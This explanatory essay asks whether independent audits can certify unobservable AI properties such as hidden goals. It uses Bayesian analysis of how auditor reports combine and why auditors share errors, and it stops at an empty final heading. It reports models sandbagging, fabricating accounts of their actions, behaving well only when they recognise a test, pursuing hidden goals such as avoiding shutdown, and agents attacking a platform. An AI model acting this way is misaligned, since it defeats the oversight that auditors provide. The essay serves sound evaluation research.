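# Whether independent audits can certify properties of AI systems that cannot be observed directly

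## What auditors are asked to certify and why it cannot be seen

In a third-party audit of artificial intelligence (AI), an outside body examines an AI system or its developer, checks claims and reports a conclusion. Accountants do similar work on company finances, as do testing laboratories on food and consumer products. AI auditing is only a few years old, but lawmakers have begun to rely on it. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires developers of the most capable ("frontier") models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California passed two laws in September that determine who may audit AI systems there but do not require any company to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying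 Independent AI Auditors*. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI laboratories had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

The two states define audits fairly modestly. The Illinois auditor assesses whether a developer substantially complies with the statute and how good its internal controls are. California's definition likewise covers the controls, processes and systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A competent person can check most of that by reading records and talking to staff. The larger worries about AI concern properties that no measurement shows directly, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it pursues anything its developers never intended. People must infer these unobservable properties from behaviour, internal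 data or training history. Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that auditors have no agreed standard for what a rigorous examination involves.

### Who examines AI systems, and how

The field is small. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do, partly by the length of the software tasks they complete. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research specialises in studying deception by AI models and works with the leading developers on tests before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body whose mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds AI tools for inspecting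 other AI systems. When its staff tested OpenAI's o3 model before release, they found that it persistently fabricated accounts of actions it had taken for users.

People use the words "audit", "red teaming" and "reporting" loosely, though the activities produce different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A red team consists of people or AI agents who try to make a system fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member developers, makes a similar distinction. In confirmatory work, outsiders review the developer's own tests and reasoning; in adversarial testing, they attack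 the safeguards with techniques that a malicious user might try. A red team has done its job once it hands over the transcript of a failure. Most of the difficulty in auditing starts when no failure is found, because the auditor must still give a conclusion.

People can report only what they have noticed. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report certain safety incidents and separately protects employees who raise concerns. Brundage and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a complement to audits, and they list user complaints among the material a company might let its auditor see. Such reports can expose a problem that every test missed, but an empty complaints file is weak evidence that no problem exists.

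### Three kinds of claim

The claim that a model gave a particular answer to a chemistry question is *observable*, because anyone with the transcript can check it.

The claim that the model can solve chemistry problems of this type is already an inference. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and it distinguishes competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it. Nobody observes competence, but the claim is still *demonstrable* because a good enough performance settles it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a system completes a task, the success conclusively establishes the capability. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question establishes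 very little, but nobody produces a working attack on a piece of software by guessing.

Some inferred claims are also negative, for example, that a model cannot do a certain thing or has no hidden goal. The Frontier Model Forum gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of the safety claims that reviewers examine. A thousand transcripts in which the model gives no useful help show only what happened in those conversations, whereas the claim also covers conversations that nobody has held yet.

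Investigators can observe some facts directly but must infer others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators could count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, but they could only infer the motive for the attack.

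### Why one success outweighs many failures

AISI has a cybersecurity exercise called "The Last Ones", a practice network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to work through. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that the institute tested could complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and they serve as a measure of how much computing an agent may spend on a task.)

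Suppose an auditor had set the limit at 10 million tokens, run the exercise fifty times, recorded fifty failures and written that the model cannot complete it. That conclusion would be false even though every log was accurate, because a single completed run at a higher token limit shows that the model can do it. Another five hundred runs at the old limit would only have made the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

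An audit can show that a model can do X by finding one arrangement of prompts, tools, budget and further training under which it does. Showing that the model cannot do X would require ruling out every such arrangement, including those invented after the audit, and an audit can try only a finite number.

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tooling or training to try to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* assigns it a critical role in safety work because, done well, it keeps people from underestimating a model. Budget is only one part of elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited just 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory bug. After researchers built new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, the same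 model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A capability claim that leaves out the elicitation used is therefore, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it, really a claim about a testing configuration.

Auditors could keep raising the budget until the score levels off. AISI is trying to work out something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets", and treats any score still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. This practice would catch the mistake in the fifty-run example, if the auditor could pay for it. But a score that levels off with one set of tools and prompts might rise again with better scaffolding.

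Barnett and Thiergart themselves concede a more promising way to reduce the problem. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, auditors need to show only that they are better than any likely attacker at bringing out the capability, and that they tried and failed. This is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that nothing could bring it out. But Barnett and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that evaluations met even this standard, and they pointed out that an attacker who steals the model is in much the same position as the auditor. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that causes harm on its own, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

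When a test fails to find a capability, that is some evidence that the capability is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to succeed if the capability were present, which a count of failed runs does not show.

### Hidden capabilities and hidden goals

A hidden capability is something a model can do but does not show in auditors' tests. In the practice network example, the capability stayed hidden because of the auditor's budget. A model may also hide a capability by sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability on a test so that testers underestimate it. Developers can train a model to do this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to roughly match the capability profile of a weaker model.

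Mahran formalizes the asymmetry as a theorem. Any agent, human or machine, sorts what it encounters into classes whose members it cannot tell apart, and its responses can depend only on the class. For example, an evaluator might be able to tell French from Spanish but not Parisian French from Quebec French. A model that confuses French with Spanish must respond identically to both, and the evaluator will catch it once the tests include the right pair. A model that distinguishes all three can respond as though it distinguished only French from Spanish, and its replies will then match those of a model that makes exactly the same distinctions as the evaluator. Passing the test therefore establishes a minimum for what the model can distinguish, but no maximum. If a stronger model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of behaviour can expose it.

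The result concerns only the power to draw distinctions, which is necessary for a capability but not sufficient. It also assumes that the model can work out how the evaluator perceives things and can compute whatever reply the imitation requires, and real models may be less able to do either. Even with these limits, Mahran's practical conclusion holds. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model cooperated with the test.

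A hidden goal is a stable tendency to pursue an outcome that the model's developers did not intend and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. It is hard to establish even that a model has one. Evaluators sometimes build "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently do harm without detection. Barnett and Thiergart argue that these can demonstrate misalignment but can never give robust evidence of alignment. They seem right about alignment but a little too generous about misalignment, because one bad act in a honeypot does not show whether a stable tendency or some oddity of the set-up produced it. Researchers at Anthropic, writing about their own audits in 2026, said that how much a striking transcript counts as evidence depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one.

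The last question arises because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Some models also respond differently to particular people. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports such shifts when a model took its user for a known AI researcher. If a model had a hidden goal and could recognise an audit, it might behave well only in the conversations that auditors collect.

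### Why access to the weights does not settle it

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds, and the intermediate values it computes while handling an input. Brundage and colleagues also describe an intermediate level, gray-box access, which might include the model's written reasoning or the probabilities behind its word choices. They note that most outside evaluators today work with black-box access.

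An auditor who has a model's weights still cannot read its goals directly from them. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that auditors of conventional software assume they can inspect the code. Code often makes its purpose plain. For example, a programmer can find the line that sends customer data to an advertiser. A model's weights include everything in the model that shapes its behaviour, but no programmer wrote them. A training process adjusted billions of numbers until the outputs improved, and none of those numbers is labelled with an aim. A model's goal, if it has one, is a pattern in what it would do across a great range of situations, most of which nobody has ever run.

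The auditor can run more tests, but they will still be a finite sample. The auditor can also try to read the model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to signal when some concept is active inside the model. The auditor must still infer the property from the reading. Whoever builds a probe for deception has to decide what counts as deception and find examples of it, and the probe may respond to something that merely accompanies those examples. When the probe detects nothing, the evidence is even weaker. Mahran shows that if a probe gives the same reading for two different internal states, that reading cannot rule out either of them.

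White-box access is still worth having. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that safety training can suppress the expression of a misaligned goal while leaving its underlying representation in place, and that signs of the goal are harder to train away in a model's internal activity than in its outputs. An auditor who sees only outputs could miss such a goal. An auditor with deeper access has a better chance of finding it, but may still have to explain what it means to find nothing.

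Developers already engage several outside auditors at once. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that both AISI and Apollo Research examined pre-release snapshots for Anthropic in 2025. If several such auditors search a model for a hidden goal and find none, each report, if honest, describes what the auditors did and saw, which others could have observed. A certificate that the model has no hidden goal makes a negative claim about the model itself, and readers may take it for a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower task the auditors had. They propose graded assurance levels to make that difference visible. Other researchers run auditing games, experiments that measure how often auditors miss properties planted in a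 model. What does agreement among several outside auditors establish, and is it enough for a certificate?

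## How agreeing reports change the probability of a claim

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and three auditors then examine the model. Each auditor fails to report a hidden goal in 40% of models that have one (the miss rate) and reports one in 10% of models that don't (the false-alarm rate). These figures are invented, and real miss rates are hard to find, but they are enough to calculate how much agreement among the three should change the regulator's estimate.

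Among 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal and 900 do not. The first auditor wrongly clears 40 of the 100 and rightly clears 810 of the 900, so 40 of the 850 cleared models, or 4.7%, have a hidden goal. The second auditor examines those 850 and clears 16 of the 40 and 729 of the 810, which lowers the proportion to 2.1%. A third all-clear lowers it to 1.0%.

Alarms move the probability much further. The first auditor flags 60 of the 100 models that have a hidden goal and 90 of the 900 that do not, so one alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 40%, while three alarms raise it to 96%.

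### The rule for combining reports

The counting follows a general rule, which is easiest to state in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 60% divided by 10%, or 6, and an all-clear has a ratio of 40% divided by 90%, or about 0.44.

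Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in, relates the odds after two reports to the odds before them. If G is the claim and R1 and R2 are the reports, and the vertical bar means "given", then:

P(G | R1, R2) / P(not G | R1, R2) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(R1, R2 | G) / P(R1, R2 | not G)]

The last term concerns the pair of reports together, and an auditor's error rates do not determine it. It splits into two parts if the reports are conditionally independent, which means that once the truth is fixed, one auditor's report gives no further information about another's. The probability of both reports given G is then P(R1 | G) × P(R2 | G), and the same holds given not G. The argument works for any number of reports:

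posterior odds = prior odds × LR1 × LR2 × … × LRn

Here LR1 is the likelihood ratio of the first report, LR2 that of the second, and so on. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, each of three all-clear reports multiplies the odds by 0.44.

| Reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One all-clear | 0.44 | 4.7% |
| Two all-clears | 0.20 | 2.1% |
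| Three all-clears | 0.088 | 1.0% |
| One alarm | 6 | 40% |
| Two alarms | 36 | 80% |
| Three alarms | 216 | 96% |
| Two all-clears and one alarm | 1.19 | 11.6% |

Conditionally independent reports can still be correlated. Before anyone has reported, the chance that the second auditor will raise an alarm is 15%. Once the first auditor has raised one, it is 30%, even if the two have never communicated, because the first alarm makes a hidden goal more likely and a hidden goal makes a second alarm more likely. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) makes the same point about witnesses to a robbery. Honest witnesses who never met will still tend to agree, since the same facts influence them all. The reports are conditionally independent only if nothing other than the facts connects them. If auditors share a source of error, the multiplication overstates how strongly their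 agreement supports the claim.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (*When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, 2017) note that two testimonies in a criminal trial may be independent in the ordinary sense and still be no more trustworthy than one. Two are better than one if the crime accounts for any connection between them. Atkinson and Peijnenburg add that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a second auditor who is slightly dependent on the first may still be useful.

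Applying the rule also requires a prior, and nobody can look up the proportion of AI models that have hidden goals. A regulator who started with a 50% probability that a model has hidden goals would be at 8.1% after three all-clears, while one who started at 1% would be below 0.1%. The two could still agree that the reports had cut the odds by a factor of about 11. Auditors can therefore report how strong their evidence is without choosing a prior, but they need one to state a probability.

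### How many witnesses are enough?

David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748, reprinted in 1910) argues that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless the falsehood of the report would be more miraculous than the event itself. In the example above, a single alarm fails this test. Out of 1,000 models, the first auditor raises 90 false alarms and only 60 true ones, so the alarm is more likely to be false than true. Two alarms on the same model pass, because the auditors both flag 36 models correctly and only 9 wrongly.

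Hume thought that uniform testimony could establish some extraordinary events but not others. If authors in every language reported eight days of darkness over the whole earth from January 1, 1600, and travellers everywhere found the same tradition, he would have philosophers accept it as certain. He thought that the decay of nature made such an event somewhat credible. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died, lain buried for a month and then returned to govern for three years, even if every historian of England reported it. He would sooner attribute the reports to human "knavery and folly" than accept a violation of the laws of nature.

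Charles Babbage, a mathematician best known for designing mechanical computers, accepted Hume's test in *Chapter X. On Hume's Argument against Miracles* (1838) but denied that testimony must always fail it. He imagined two witnesses, strangers to each other, who are each right 99 times in 100. In 10,000 pairs of statements, they agree on the truth 9,801 times, disagree 198 times and are both wrong once. Six such witnesses would all be wrong once in a trillion times. Babbage estimated the odds against a dead man's return to life, on Hume's own principles, at 200 billion to one, so all six being wrong was five times as improbable as the miracle. The odds rule gives nearly the same answer. Each witness has a likelihood ratio of 99, so six who agree turn odds of 200 billion to one against the miracle into nearly five to one in favour.

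In a technical note to the book, which the Victorian Web reproduces, Babbage generalised the result. He showed that some finite number of witnesses can establish a miracle, however improbable, provided that each is right more often than wrong. If the odds against the event are about a trillion to one and each witness tells ten truths for every falsehood, 25 witnesses are enough. Thirteen would already make the event more likely than not, but Babbage also wanted their joint falsehood to be as improbable as the miracle was at the start, which takes the other twelve.

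Babbage's arithmetic is sound, but he assumed there was no collusion and admitted that nobody had yet collected the facts needed to treat it mathematically. Hume suspected collusion in the case of the queen. Six witnesses can supply odds of a trillion to one only if the chance that something misled all six together is less than one in a trillion. The same applies to auditors. If their errors were independent, six all-clears would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to below one in a thousand, and fifteen would lower it to below one in a million. In a field as small as AI auditing, it would be hard to find fifteen auditors whose errors were independent.

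Babbage also described each witness by one number, the share of the witness's statements that are true. McGrew and McGrew (2012), in *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous*, trace this approach to a formula that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in the eighteenth century. They object that it leaves out much that matters about the circumstances of the testimony, and that it pushes people towards either extreme scepticism or too much trust. Describing an auditor takes at least two numbers, because a miss and a false alarm are different mistakes. Even two may be too few, since an auditor with an average miss rate of 40% might find nearly every crude hidden goal and almost no subtle ones. The average would then mislead anyone worried about subtle goals.

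### Why auditors should not take a vote

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, applies when a group chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

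Going with the majority of the three auditors in the example would reduce the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2.8%, but it would still miss 35% of hidden goals, not much better than the 40% that one auditor misses. A majority vote gives an alarm and an all-clear equal weight, although an alarm is much stronger evidence. When two auditors find nothing and the third raises an alarm, the majority clears the model, but by the odds rule the probability of a hidden goal is 11.6%, slightly higher than before the audits.

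Majority voting increases the share of hidden goals missed when each auditor misses more than half of them. With a miss rate of 60%, a majority of three would miss 65%, and adding auditors would make this worse, because Condorcet's competence assumption fails for models that have a hidden goal. An all-clear from such an auditor would still be weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal, and the odds rule would treat it as weak evidence. Treating one alarm as enough would reduce the misses in the original example to 6.4%, but the three auditors would then wrongly flag 27% of models without hidden goals. The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

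In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) dispute the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are infallible. They argue that the conclusion rests on unjustified premises, and that independence and competence are in tension with each other. They defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) had already proved a theorem with weaker premises, under which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. These results support hiring a second auditor, but they don't justify treating a claim as certain even if ten auditors agree on it.

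### Why agreement on detail is stronger

So far an alarm has meant only that the auditor reports some hidden goal, but real auditors would normally say which one. Suppose that there are 20 goals a model might have, that an auditor who detects a real goal always names it correctly, and that a mistaken auditor is equally likely to name any of the 20.

If the model has a hidden goal, the probability that two auditors both find it, and so name the same goal, is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If it has none, they name the same goal only if both raise false alarms, with probability 0.1 × 0.1, and the second happens to name the same goal as the first, with probability 1 in 20. The probability of both happening is 0.0005. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.36 / 0.0005, or 720, compared with 36 for two bare alarms, which name no goal. Two auditors who name the same goal raise the probability of a hidden goal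 from 10% to 98.8%, which is higher than three bare alarms would raise it.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why agreement between independent reports makes a claim more probable, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but the witnesses would be very unlikely to agree if they were not telling the truth, since each false witness could have picked any of a great number of "equally possible choices". Lewis compared such chance agreement to drawing the one white marble from a large lot several times in a row.

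False alarms seldom name every goal equally often, however, because auditors of AI models have read the same papers and worry about the same things. Suppose that half of all false alarms name one familiar goal, such as avoiding shutdown, while real hidden goals are still equally likely to be any of the 20. Two alarms that both name the familiar goal then have a likelihood ratio of 7.2 and leave the probability at 44%, compared with 80% for two alarms that name no goal. If both auditors name the same one of the other 19 goals, the ratio is about 2,600. Both ratios assume that the auditors are conditionally independent, even though they tend to make the same wrong guesses.

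*Testimony*, a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), discusses a similar effect as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence in an implausible story than in a plausible one. A strange, specific finding that two auditors reach separately deserves more attention than one everybody expected.

A report of no hidden goal contains no such detail to match. Two auditors who find none write the same conclusion whether they searched well or badly, so the match between their reports leaves the combined likelihood ratio at 0.20.

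### When the witnesses may be worthless

Lewis thought that agreement could turn weak reports into strong evidence, but only if each report had some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, while defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. He argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if nobody had any reason to trust them individually.

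Olsson settled this version of the dispute in Lewis's favour with an argument that he later developed in the book *Against Coherence* (2005). He showed that if the reports are conditionally independent and each one, taken alone, leaves the probability of its content unchanged, then all of them together leave it unchanged too. In the odds rule, such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of ones gives 1. An auditor who clears nine models in ten without looking at them has a miss rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A hundred all-clears from such auditors would leave a 10% probability of a hidden goal unchanged.

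Agreement between auditors is evidence for a claim only if they are more likely to agree on it when it is true. It is easy to make BonJour's mistake of treating agreement as evidence just because it would be unlikely by chance. If two auditors each picked a model's goal out of a hat, they would be unlikely to pick the same one, but they would be just as unlikely to agree on a goal the model did have, because their picks don't depend on the model.

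Michael Huemer, who published an earlier proof of the same kind in 1997, later decided that two of Olsson's premises, conditional independence and the definition of a worthless report, did not capture what coherentists mean. He proposed other conditions under which agreement can raise the probability of a claim. Olsson replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Huemer showed only that this can happen, not that it must, and that conditional independence has proved useful in many other fields. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) finds a narrower exception to results like Olsson's, which do not apply when the testimonies also agree on incidental details.

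The exception matters because people are usually unsure whether an auditor is worthless, and agreement can then be evidence about the auditors. Suppose that two auditors use a new method. It may work as well as in the example, or it may be worthless, flagging 10% of models regardless of what they contain and naming one of the 20 goals at random. Both auditors are about 73 times more likely to name the same goal if the method works than if it is worthless. They are slightly more likely to both find nothing if the method is worthless, because a working method would sometimes have found something, so two all-clears give no reason to trust an unproven method. Incidental details might help a little. If both reports described the same odd but harmless habit of the model, readers would at least know that both auditors had looked closely.

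### Why a score for agreement is not enough

Philosophers have proposed several measures of coherence, or how well a set of reports fits together. Such a measure would be useful if we could use it to decide how far to believe the reports. One divides the probability that all the reported propositions are true by the probability that at least one of them is. It gives the maximum score of 1 whenever witnesses say exactly the same thing. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. In the running example, it gives a score of 1.1 to two all-clears, 10 to two alarms that name no goal, and 200 to two alarms that name the same one of 20 equally likely goals. Olsson suggests that the first measures agreement and the second measures how striking the agreement is.

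No measure of this kind can do the whole job. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that four plausible assumptions cannot all hold:

- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported propositions.
- It applies to sets of any size.
- It puts all such sets in a consistent order, so that of any two sets one is at least as coherent as the other.
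- More coherent information deserves more belief, other things being equal.

The other things include the witnesses' reliability and the prior probability that all their reports are true. The witnesses are conditionally independent, equally reliable, and neither perfect nor worthless.

The proof uses two sets of three reports. In each set, three auditors each report a different symptom of a hidden goal, and the prior probability that all three symptoms are real is 5%. In the first set, there is a 30% chance that exactly two are real, a 10% chance that exactly one is, and a 55% chance that none are. In the second, these chances are 20%, 70% and 5%. If each report is ten times as probable when its symptom is real as when it is not, the three reports raise the probability that all three symptoms are real to 61% in the first set and 65% in the second. If each report is only twice as probable,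 that probability rises to 17% in the first set and 15% in the second.

The order flips because reliable auditors seldom make two mistakes at once, so the main risk with them is that a single symptom is false, which is more likely in the first set. With less reliable auditors, double mistakes become common, and the second set has a 70% chance of needing exactly two mistakes. Whichever set one calls more coherent, it deserves less belief than the other at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest of the four assumptions is that all sets can be ordered, since some may not be comparable.

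Olsson's own impossibility theorem covers the simpler case in which two witnesses make the same claim. It also assumes that they are conditionally independent and individually credible, but it treats their reliability as uncertain, so their agreement can change the estimate of it. Olsson fixes the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable and varies the prior probability of the claim. He proves that no measure of coherence can both give different scores to different cases of this kind and always give the higher score to the case where the claim is more likely to be true given the reports. Agreement on a less probable claim is stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable, but the claim also starts with a lower probability. Which effect is larger depends on how much one trusted the witnesses beforehand.

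Coherence can still be useful as a rule of thumb despite these theorems. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, which the encyclopedia entry also describes, greater coherence went with greater probability in most cases for almost all the established measures. The three-auditor calculation also still holds. When every auditor reports on the same claim, Bovens and Hartmann's formula reduces to the odds rule, and the auditors' error rates determine how much their reports change the odds. But those rates have to be estimated from evidence other than the agreement. Three auditors with a miss rate of 80% could agree just as completely that a model has no hidden goal, and the probability that it has one would still be 7.2%.

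## Why independent auditors can make the same mistake

A regulator can check whether auditors are independent as organisations, meaning that they have different owners and staff, reach their conclusions separately and have no stake in the result. Auditors can meet all these criteria and still produce reports that are not conditionally independent, as the odds rule requires them to be.

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes causal dependence, where one person's opinion influences another's, from probabilistic dependence, where opinions are correlated for any reason. For example, jurors who never speak to each other might all think better of a defendant on sunny days. Even if we already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun was shining, which makes a second vote to acquit more likely. The odds rule requires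 the votes to be independent given the truth alone, but these votes are independent only given both the truth and the weather.

### What auditors have in common

Every auditor of a model examines the version the developer provides, often a snapshot from before release. If the developer trains the model further after taking the snapshot, or runs it behind a filter that blocks suspicious answers, none of the auditors examines the model the public will use. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a similar case in which jurors can learn the truth only through shared evidence, such as a fingerprint, so adding jurors doesn't help if the fingerprint is misleading.

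Auditors may also run the same tests. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes *Petri*, an auditing tool that uses an AI model to test researchers' hypotheses about misbehaviour by inventing scenarios and holding long conversations with the model under examination. If two firms use it with the same list of hypotheses, both will overlook a goal that isn't on the list.

These tools produce more transcripts than people can read, so auditors often use another AI model, called a judge, to grade them. If two firms use the same judge and it grades a skilful evasion as an honest answer, both firms will make the same error.

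Even auditors who avoid these problems may draw the same wrong inference from a model's behaviour to its goals. Suppose they all assume that a model with a hidden goal would pursue it when given a chance to do so unobserved. If the goal affects only projects that last for weeks, none of their short tests will detect it, however much the tests differ.

A model that recognises tests might also behave well for every auditor, so that they all miss the same problem. Auditors who depend on the same developers for money and access might all hesitate to report the same findings.

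### The three auditors with a shared blind spot

Suppose every auditor misses the same 20% of hidden goals, and each independently misses 25% of the rest. Each auditor's miss rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%, as before. Testing the auditors one at a time would not reveal any difference.

Among 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and 20 of those goals are in the blind spot. All three auditors clear these 20 models. On average, they also all clear 1.25 of the other 80. The total is 21.25 models with hidden goals, compared with 6.4 when the misses were independent. The false alarms have not changed, so all three still clear 656 of the 900 models without a hidden goal. After three all-clears, the probability of a hidden goal is therefore 3.1% instead of 1.0%.

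In general, if b is the proportion of goals in the blind spot and m is the miss rate for other goals, then

P(all n auditors miss) = b + (1 − b) × mⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of auditors grows, but b stays the same, so the chance that all of them miss a hidden goal never falls below 20%. A fourth all-clear would slightly raise the probability of a hidden goal, to 3.3%, because each auditor clears every model whose goal is in the blind spot but only 90% of models with no hidden goal. Even if the auditors found every other hidden goal and never raised a false alarm, they would clear 20 models with hidden goals along with the 900 that have none, so 2.2% of the models they cleared would have a hidden goal.

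Shared errors can also make alarms weaker evidence. Suppose misses are independent again, but 5% of models without a hidden goal have a harmless quirk that makes every auditor raise a false alarm. Each auditor's other false alarms are independent and just frequent enough to keep its overall false-alarm rate at 10%. Three alarms would then raise the probability of a hidden goal to only 32%, compared with 96% in the original example.

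### How many auditors is a panel worth?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources have errors of equal variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the effective number of sources is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

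Ten auditors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent auditors. Adding more auditors with the same correlation cannot raise this effective number above 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.

The formula suits cases where auditors each estimate a quantity, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice, and their estimates are then averaged. If n independent estimates each have variance v, their average has variance v/n. A correlation of r between each pair of errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an equally precise average. The formula doesn't give the chance that all the auditors miss the same goal, because that chance depends on more than the correlation between pairs.

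In the blind-spot example, the auditors' misses on models with hidden goals have a correlation of 0.375. The correlation would be the same without a blind spot if half of the hidden goals were easy to find and half were hard, and each auditor missed 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. The table gives the chance that every auditor misses a hidden goal.

| Auditors | Independent misses | Shared blind spot | Half easy, half hard |
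|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% | 1.4% |

Ten auditors are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones under the formula in both dependent cases, but the chance that all ten miss a goal is 20% in one case and 1.4% in the other. A regulator who had compared the auditors only in pairs could not tell which case applied.

### Programs that people wrote separately

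The best-known test of whether people working separately make mistakes independently comes from software engineering. Engineers had proposed having several teams each write a version of the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. Airbus already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

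*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed on the million tests, and the worst succeeded on 99% of them.

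If the programs had failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. In the experiment, this happened on 1,255 tests. On two of them, eight programs failed at once.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student recognised only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Every shared fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Working at separate universities kept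 the students from copying each other, but they still found the same parts of the geometry difficult.

This was one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. But it has also held for programs written by AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the agents the same specification and tested the 48 programs that passed the initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. Many pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, including programs written in different languages by agents from different companies. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

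### Language models' shared errors

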